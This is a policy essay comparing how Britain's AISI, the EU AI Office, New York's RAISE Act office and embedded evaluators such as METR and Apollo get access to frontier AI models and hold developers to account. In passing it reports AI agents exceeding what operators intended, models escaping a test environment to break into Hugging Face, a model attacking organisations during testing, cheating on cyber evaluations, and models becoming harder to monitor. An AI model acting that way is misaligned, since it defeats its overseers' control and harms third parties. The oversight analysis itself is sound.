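The test also affected someone outside it, which can't happen when an examiner reads a bank's loan files. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, the AI minister said that AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026). Before handing over a model, developers can therefore reasonably ask how AISI will contain it.

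AISI publishes a lot, but many of its results describe models as a group. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could handle had been doubling every five months since late 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government report crediting AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. These figures help to show how fast the danger is growing and that the testers are useful, but not which developer was slow to fix a serious weakness.

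Reports on named models can also come out too late for the public to influence a release, as happened with the joint British and American report on OpenAI's o1.

In 2024 a House of Commons committee asked AISI to disclose which models it had tested before release, summarize the results and say whether it had requested changes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. AISI could publish this information without revealing how to attack a model. A regularly published list of tested models would also have revealed the interruption in testing in September 2026, which the public learned about from the press.

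### The dispute over who tests first

On 9 September 2026 news organisations reported that Anthropic had not given AISI access to its new model, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that this was the first time AISI had not taken part in pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier models.

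An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

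A British official confirmed the report the next day. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to include international partners.

The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies released on 22 September. Kelly asked both companies to confirm this for *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), but neither had replied by publication. It is therefore less clear whether OpenAI complied than whether Anthropic did.

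The American argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help an attacker, so a government might want to repair its own systems before more people get access. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, which gives Britain an equally good reason to want an early warning.

If AISI tested second, it also might not get to test a model before release at all. If a developer released the model promptly after the American review, which can last up to 30 days, AISI would have almost no time to find a problem and get it fixed.

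On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the disruption seems to have lasted at least a month.

Britain regained only what it had before when the White House reversed its ban, though Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK". The Straits Times reported that American developers can give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. But they still don't have to, and the White House can make the same request again.

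A White House official told CNBC that summer that companies took part in the American arrangements voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. But the administration had forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, so the company had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. Britain had no comparable power over Anthropic. A bank operating in Britain would risk its licence if it withheld records from its British supervisor at the US government's request, but AISI issues no licence that it could revoke.

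### The argument over a British law

In 2024, long before the dispute, the Commons science and technology committee raised concerns about reports that AISI could not get some developers' models before release, according to Computer Weekly. The Labour government that took office that July agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to put AISI on a statutory footing.

SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the aim of the promised law as strengthening AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers. Such a law could protect AISI's director and make the institute harder to abolish, but AISI would still be unable to demand access to a model. The campaign group ControlAI wants to make AISI an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. By November 2026 AISI had neither a statute nor regulatory powers.

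Two parliamentary committees called for more that autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) urged the government to act immediately. The committee wanted a new law and an oversight body "with teeth", in the words of Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). The committee was mainly worried about discrimination, privacy and whether people harmed by AI could get redress, so a bill based on its report might do little for AISI's testers.

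In October, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The following month, its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the British approach, including no legal powers to get access to models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims and no power to stop a release. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

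Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British bill, and Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that Britain might lose access to the best models, which come from the United States and China. He told the BBC, "This is not something any one country could pass a law for" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

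A less flattering explanation, from *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), is that the government has struggled to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

Reynolds has a point. The business committee accepts that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, and a company that disliked a British law could release its models elsewhere first. British businesses would then lose more than AISI would gain. But AISI lost early access in September even though Britain had passed no law, so avoiding legislation doesn't protect early testing.

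The risk that developers will leave the British market also depends on what the law requires. A developer might leave to avoid needing a licence for every model. It would have much less reason to leave if it only had to give AISI two or three weeks' access to each major model it plans to sell in Britain, especially if it already does so voluntarily. The European Union has put powers over AI developers into law, so Britain can watch whether they keep selling in the EU.

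A British law would not settle a conflict with Washington, though. If the White House told a developer to wait and British law required it to share the model, the developer would probably obey the government that could shut down its business. Only an agreement with the United States could prevent that, and it would have to include a specific American promise that AISI can test a model at the same time as CAISI, not just general principles.

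### Whether voluntary access makes testers timid

The best argument for voluntary access is that it encourages developers to share more than a law would require. Computer Weekly reported that Narayan praised AISI for "working directly with developers" to find and fix flaws before models come into wide use. A law that makes a company hand over a model can't easily make its engineers volunteer their doubts about it. If a company felt under attack, it could reduce cooperation such as Anthropic's frequent contact with government testers to the legal minimum.

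Banks talk freely to examiners who could compel them to answer, which suggests that legal powers don't necessarily destroy goodwill. The wish to preserve goodwill is therefore a good reason to write a British law carefully, but not a strong reason to do without one.

The main argument against relying on a company's goodwill is that testers who need access to its next model may hesitate to embarrass it. One New York Fed examiner felt the same hesitation about Goldman Sachs, even though the Fed had legal powers it could use.

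AISI's record suggests some willingness to challenge developers. In 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it disagreed with Anthropic over why newer models had improved on Mythos 5. But the Mythos 5 findings became public months after the model was in use, too late to delay its launch. A public warning before a launch that a model was not ready would be a better test of AISI's independence. The science is immature, which is a respectable reason to avoid verdicts on individual models, but this also makes it hard to tell scientific caution from fear of losing access.

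Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on pre-release testing. They suggest it help build a British industry of private AI testers and do more research in neglected areas, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. These changes would leave AISI with useful work if developers withheld their models again. They would not replace early testing, because private testers also need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

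Parliament could make AISI more independent without giving it the power to demand anything. A short law could require it to publish regularly which models it tested before release, which models it asked for and did not get, and whether developers fixed the serious problems it found. AISI's staff would then not have to decide each time whether to publish something that might lose them access, because the law would require them to publish it. A developer could still refuse to share a model, but AISI would have to make the refusal public.

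## The EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act: powers written into law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission demand much of what the British institute has to ask for. The Commission can obtain a developer's documents, test its models and fine it for refusing. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) puts a new AI office inside the department that supervises the state's banks. Neither law makes a developer wait for government approval before releasing a model.

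The AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. National regulators police most other uses of AI, but only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It does so through its AI Office.

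### One case, from the first letter to a fine

Suppose a developer with €20 billion in annual revenue sells a model in the EU, and researchers suspect that the model can plan attacks on power grids.

The warning might come from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under *Article 90*, in the Commission's online text of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission may use its powers but doesn't have to.

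The AI Office can start with a "structured dialogue", a preliminary discussion with the developer. The first formal step is usually a letter under Article 91, which lets the Commission request the documents the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The letter must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

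Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents the developer provides are not enough to judge compliance, for example because they leave out the developer's own hacking tests. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. In either case, it must consult the Board first. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can request access to the model, including its source code.

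The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, specifies that access may extend to the model's weights, the servers that run it and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal the test questions.

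If the experts confirm the danger, *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the developer fix the model, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The developer may offer its own fixes during another structured dialogue, and the Commission can make that offer binding and take no further action. According to a recital in Springlex's copy of the Act, developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on product inspections. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect.

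The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request for these measures. If the developer keeps selling the model unchanged, the Commission can open formal proceedings and send it preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. It can see the documents that the findings cite, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the unredacted versions if they promise not to share them. Neither the developer nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal papers.

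Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for this developer is €600 million. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Formal steps such as a request for information restart that period, but the total is normally limited to ten years.

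This gives the AI Office a right to deeper technical access than CAISI or AISI can insist on, but the Office still lacks some of a bank examiner's powers. Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter a developer's premises or question its staff under oath. They also set no timetable for evaluations, so the AI Office can go for years without evaluating a model, whereas bank examinations follow a fixed schedule.

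### What stays secret, and who may test

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials and experts who handle a developer's information to keep it confidential. This duty covers trade secrets and source code, as well as information whose release would harm an investigation or public security (Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Article 78*). Authorities may request only what they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it.

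Deletion protects the developer from later theft, but it could also make the Commission's work harder to check. The review of Silicon Valley Bank was possible because the Federal Reserve still had years of supervisory records. If the AI Office clears a model that later causes a disaster, investigators will want to know what its testers saw. The Commission could keep its testers' notes and conclusions while deleting the developer's code.

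Article 78 also differs from American bank secrecy in that it protects information authorities obtain from a company but doesn't make their findings the government's property. A developer therefore seems free to publish a critical letter from the AI Office, whereas a bank that published its examination report would break the rules. The Commission can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it. That could one day give British testers another way to learn about a model that its developer would not show them.

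The procedural regulation includes rules to keep the outside experts independent of developers. When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with developers in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and the developer can object to an appointment. The regulation does not stop an expert from joining the developer after the evaluation, although American law restricts similar moves by senior bank examiners.

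CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, had different main concerns about the draft, asking for stronger rights of defence, more legal certainty and better protection for the models. On model protection, the final text requires the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing that expert.

### In force since August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. Developers' duties had already applied for a year, but until then the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that the Commission cannot enforce the rules until August 2027 for models that were on the market before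 August 2025.

The EU had amended the Act only days earlier. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the amending law, the Digital Omnibus, to 8 July. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the start date for these powers. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that it also gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. With ChatGPT, for example, the same officials can look at both the product and the model underneath it.

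The procedural regulation entered into force eight days after the powers it governs, on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions, and that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then.

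By then the Commission had a serious case to deal with. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

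The Commission first responded on 11 September, when a spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October it disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists some of the questions: how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

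On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had publicly used the first, the power to request information, but had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine.

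Four months is not long for a new regulator, and asking for documents before demanding model weights is sensible. But American bank supervisors also started with private letters to Silicon Valley Bank, and they took too long to move beyond them. The Act sets no deadline for moving from a request to an evaluation. Three campaign groups and their supporters have urged the EU, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, to use every step up to removing models from the market.

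### Why this is not approval before release

The disputed incidents happened during internal tests, where the Act is weakest. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and another clause exempts research, testing and development before that point. Legal experts therefore doubted whether the Act applies to models that escape from a laboratory. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this question the rules' first test.

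Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Act's preamble gives this reading some support, since it calls for developers to evaluate models "in particular" before first putting them on the market. But a preamble can't create a duty that the articles exclude. The Commission would have a stronger case if the models that escaped were versions of ones already on sale in Europe.

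The Commission's nearest power to a veto is in the procedural regulation, which lets it order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It needs initial evidence of a breach, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. If the AI Office learned of such a danger the week before a launch, it could try to stop it.

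A court might not allow it. The Commission's task under the Act was to write procedures for evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue that the Commission has used them to give itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability. Even if the Commission won, it would be stopping one launch for a stated reason, and other developers would still not need permission to release their models.

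### What the code of practice adds before a launch

Most of the steps before a release come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the same legal duties.

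Signatories state in advance, in a safety framework, which risks they would accept, and commit to release a model only if it meets that standard. They also prepare a "model report" that describes the tests, the results and the reasons for releasing the model. The AI Office should get the report by the time the model goes on the market, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. Customers may then be using the model before officials have the full results.

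Signatories to the code also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model, in addition to testing it themselves. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's conditions. It can also go ahead without one if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the model's risks.

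These promises are more specific than anything the American or British governments have published about their own agreements. The code sets out what outside testers should get, including enough time and, where appropriate, versions of the model without safeguards. But the developer chooses the tester and decides whether an exception applies. In practice, testers can still get too little time, as the hurried outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show.

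The open letter makes the related criticism that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Article 92 already gives the AI Office the legal right to do so after a release, but the office would need enough skilled testers to do so often.

### An enforcer with other political aims

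The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also proposes EU laws, negotiates trade agreements and promotes European industry. Commissioners may not take instructions from governments, so a prime minister can't lawfully tell them to drop a case. It is harder to keep the Commission's own political aims out of such cases. The AI Act has no rule like the American one that bars the Treasury secretary from intervening in the OCC's individual cases.

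The same officials often both regulate AI and promote European technology. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who announced the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, is also responsible for "technological sovereignty", which includes making Europe less dependent on American technology. According to Uuk, the AI Office reported to an advisory forum in November on its enforcement and its "innovation work". Officials in Brussels could therefore have a reason to be harsh with American developers or lenient with European ones, whereas at CAISI the worry is that officials will be lenient with American companies.

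Trade adds pressure in the other direction. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the Commission had delayed an antitrust fine against Google after its trade commissioner objected, while the EU was waiting for the United States to lower tariffs on European cars. The Commission announced a fine of €2.95 billion a few days later. The delay did little harm in a case about advertising technology, but a similar one could matter a great deal if the AI Office wanted to withdraw a dangerous model. The Commission is also seeking a global agreement on AI that would need American support, which gives it another reason to time its decisions carefully.

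Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the Commission has enforced competition law in this way for decades, often against large American companies, and that courts review its decisions. Central enforcement also avoids relying on national authorities. Gao cites a parliamentary briefing showing that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for market supervision was.

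But court review mainly guards against excessive enforcement, because a developer can appeal a fine more easily than anyone can challenge a decision to leave a dangerous model alone. The scientific panel is the best check on failure to act, because its experts can issue written warnings that officials might prefer not to hear. The Commission could strengthen this check by agreeing to answer every qualified alert within a fixed time and to publish a summary of each answer.

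### New York's AI office in a bank supervisor

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to change it, and the changes became law in March 2026. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The first version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition and made the Act similar to a 2025 California law that relies on disclosure. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

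The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played in them. They can black out trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger security.

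A developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, compared with 15 days in California. It must send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models. These summaries cover a period of internal use that tests timed around a release mostly miss.

The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's state-chartered banks, including Goldman Sachs's main American bank. The office can write regulations and will publish an annual report. Large developers must give the office a statement identifying their significant owners, and they pay its costs through assessments, much as banks pay for their supervision.

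There are practical reasons for the choice. The department's staff already handle companies' secrets, and since 2017 it has required banks and insurers to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. But it can demand far less from an AI developer than from a bank:

| | State-chartered bank | Large AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examiners can look into all its affairs | The Act gives the office no power to inspect the company or test a model |
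| Information | The department can demand special reports, issue subpoenas and question people under oath | The office receives the reports and statements that the Act requires |
| Correction | The department can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice | The office cannot order a repair or delay a release |
| Last resort | The department can take over the bank | The state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty |

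The department has used its powers over banks forcefully. In August 2012 it accused the British bank Standard Chartered of hiding transactions with Iran and threatened to revoke its licence to operate in New York. Eight days later the bank agreed to pay $340 million and accept examiners on site. In March 2023 the department closed Signature Bank, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

It cannot make a comparable threat against an AI developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes, so the risk of bad publicity will probably matter more to it than a penalty of that size. The attorney general can use New York's general investigative powers to obtain records, but an investigation of a suspected violation is much narrower than a bank examination.

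This arrangement has one advantage for political independence. The governor appoints the head of the department, while voters elect the attorney general separately. A governor who wanted to protect a developer could discourage the office from pursuing a problem, but could not order the attorney general to drop a lawsuit.

The office could also become more useful than its powers suggest. It will see incident reports and internal risk assessments from several developers, so it can notice when one company takes seriously a risk that another leaves out. It could require more detail through its regulations. It would probably need a new law to send in examiners or test an unreleased model itself.

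### Washington's attempt to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from setting their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. It also directed White House officials to draft a law that would override many state AI laws.

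An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid, or persuade Congress to replace it. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws interfere with trade between states, but that argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. Developers might have more success with a free speech claim against the duty to publish safety frameworks.

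The administration could also argue that federal policy leaves no room for state rules, but its own Executive Order 14409 weakens that argument by making federal testing voluntary, which gives a state law little to conflict with. Congress could settle the question by statute. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That makes the next Congress less likely to override New York's law without imposing federal duties instead.

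## METR at Anthropic: a private evaluator modelled on bank examiners

In October 2026 Anthropic admitted resident examiners under a private agreement with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and assesses developers' safety work. No American law places such examiners inside AI companies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the plan in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on AI companies to slow down. Each company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check that it was slowing down, verify that it was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and look at how it trained its models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal, in which Amodei cites the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's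 employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

### The terms of October 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports, as Boero (2026) also emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company's other evaluators, including the consulting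 firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can read that material and tell the public what they conclude. Bank examination rests on similar reasoning, but bank examiners mostly keep their conclusions secret too.

Using the company's equipment makes theft less likely. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. But the arrangement also means the examined company runs the computers its examiners work on.

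Six people is a small team compared with the 15 to 20 examiners the Federal Reserve has assigned to each of the largest bank holding companies.

### METR's assessment of 5 November

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much faster Anthropic is improving its models now that AI does more of the research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

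METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Anthropic had already said publicly, in its August risk report, that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

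The public wording was literally accurate but more reassuring than the evidence behind it. Only someone who had seen both versions could tell the public this, and METR was free to do so.

METR was much less free to show its evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove secrets that could help rival developers move faster.

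A right to remove anything non-public is hard to reconcile with the "narrow" redactions Anthropic had announced in October. The assessment began two months before that announcement, so older terms may have applied. But if the same right covers future reports, how much Anthropic redacts will depend mostly on its own restraint.

### Why it matters that METR could mention the redactions

METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It did both, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

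Disclosing the company's edits lets readers treat the estimate as METR's judgment rather than something the published evidence establishes. If the company could edit without disclosure, readers would assume they were seeing the full basis for the conclusion. A company could then remove the best evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion itself unchanged, which would make the evaluator look careless.

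Disclosing redactions also makes them embarrassing for Anthropic. Both Bot Mutiny and Brinsa mentioned the redactions in their headlines, which gives the company a reason to redact less next time.

Readers learned less under METR's earlier agreements. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four had a right to approve the report, but until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

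Even with the notice, nobody outside METR and Anthropic can repeat the analysis in the November assessment, because they can't see the redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have settled on 1.4 from the same material.

Readers also can't judge whether each redaction was necessary. Information that would speed up a rival's research could make AI more dangerous, but keeping it secret also protects Anthropic's lead, and the stated reason for the redactions covers both purposes. An evaluator can help by giving an opinion on the redactions, as METR (2025) did when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the company's cuts to the public version justified on balance.

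Six weeks before the assessment, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, warned against relying on an evaluator's verdict alone. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, so that outside scientists have to trust the evaluators' honesty but not their judgment. Without that evidence, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and nobody would notice. Cotra also wants developers to learn from one another's safety work through these reports, because sharing it privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult.

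That aim conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, since both concern what other developers would learn. The conflict is smaller for evidence about safeguards than about the speed of research. A description of how a company checks its AI agents could help a rival make its agents safer, while a description of what made the company's research twice as fast would mainly help the rival speed up its research. Anthropic's November redactions are therefore easier to defend than similar redactions in a report on safeguards would be.

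Bank examiners publish far less about an individual bank than METR published about Anthropic, but their files are kept, and an inspector general can read them if the bank fails. A private evaluator needs a similar arrangement for its records, or the evidence may be unavailable when investigators need it.

### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement sets the subject of the assessment and the organisation's access.

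The agreements are more open than OpenAI's earlier ones. Those contracts, excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. They also made their own terms confidential, so assessors could not freely explain the conditions they had worked under.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the most detailed account of the new terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

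Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one such model. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions. The directors may therefore learn of a danger that the public cannot, much as a bank's directors do from an examination report. But unlike a bank's directors, they don't answer to a supervisor if they ignore it.

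Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has placed a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly is an essential part of the deal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

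Apollo faces a stricter rule on what it learns from conversations. It can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against publishing gossip, but it also lets OpenAI decline to confirm something true. If that happens, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The agreements developed as follows:

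| Arrangement | Control over publication | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | OpenAI approves in writing | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models | Little without permission, since the terms are confidential |
| METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | METR, but a company could first withdraw silently | Any of its non-public information | METR chose to mention only highly relevant redactions |
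| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | METR | Any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it | Apollo | Confidential information and unconfirmed staff accounts | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

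OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay makes sense while engineers fix a flaw that attackers could exploit. It would be harder to justify if the flaw was already fixed and a product launch was coming up.

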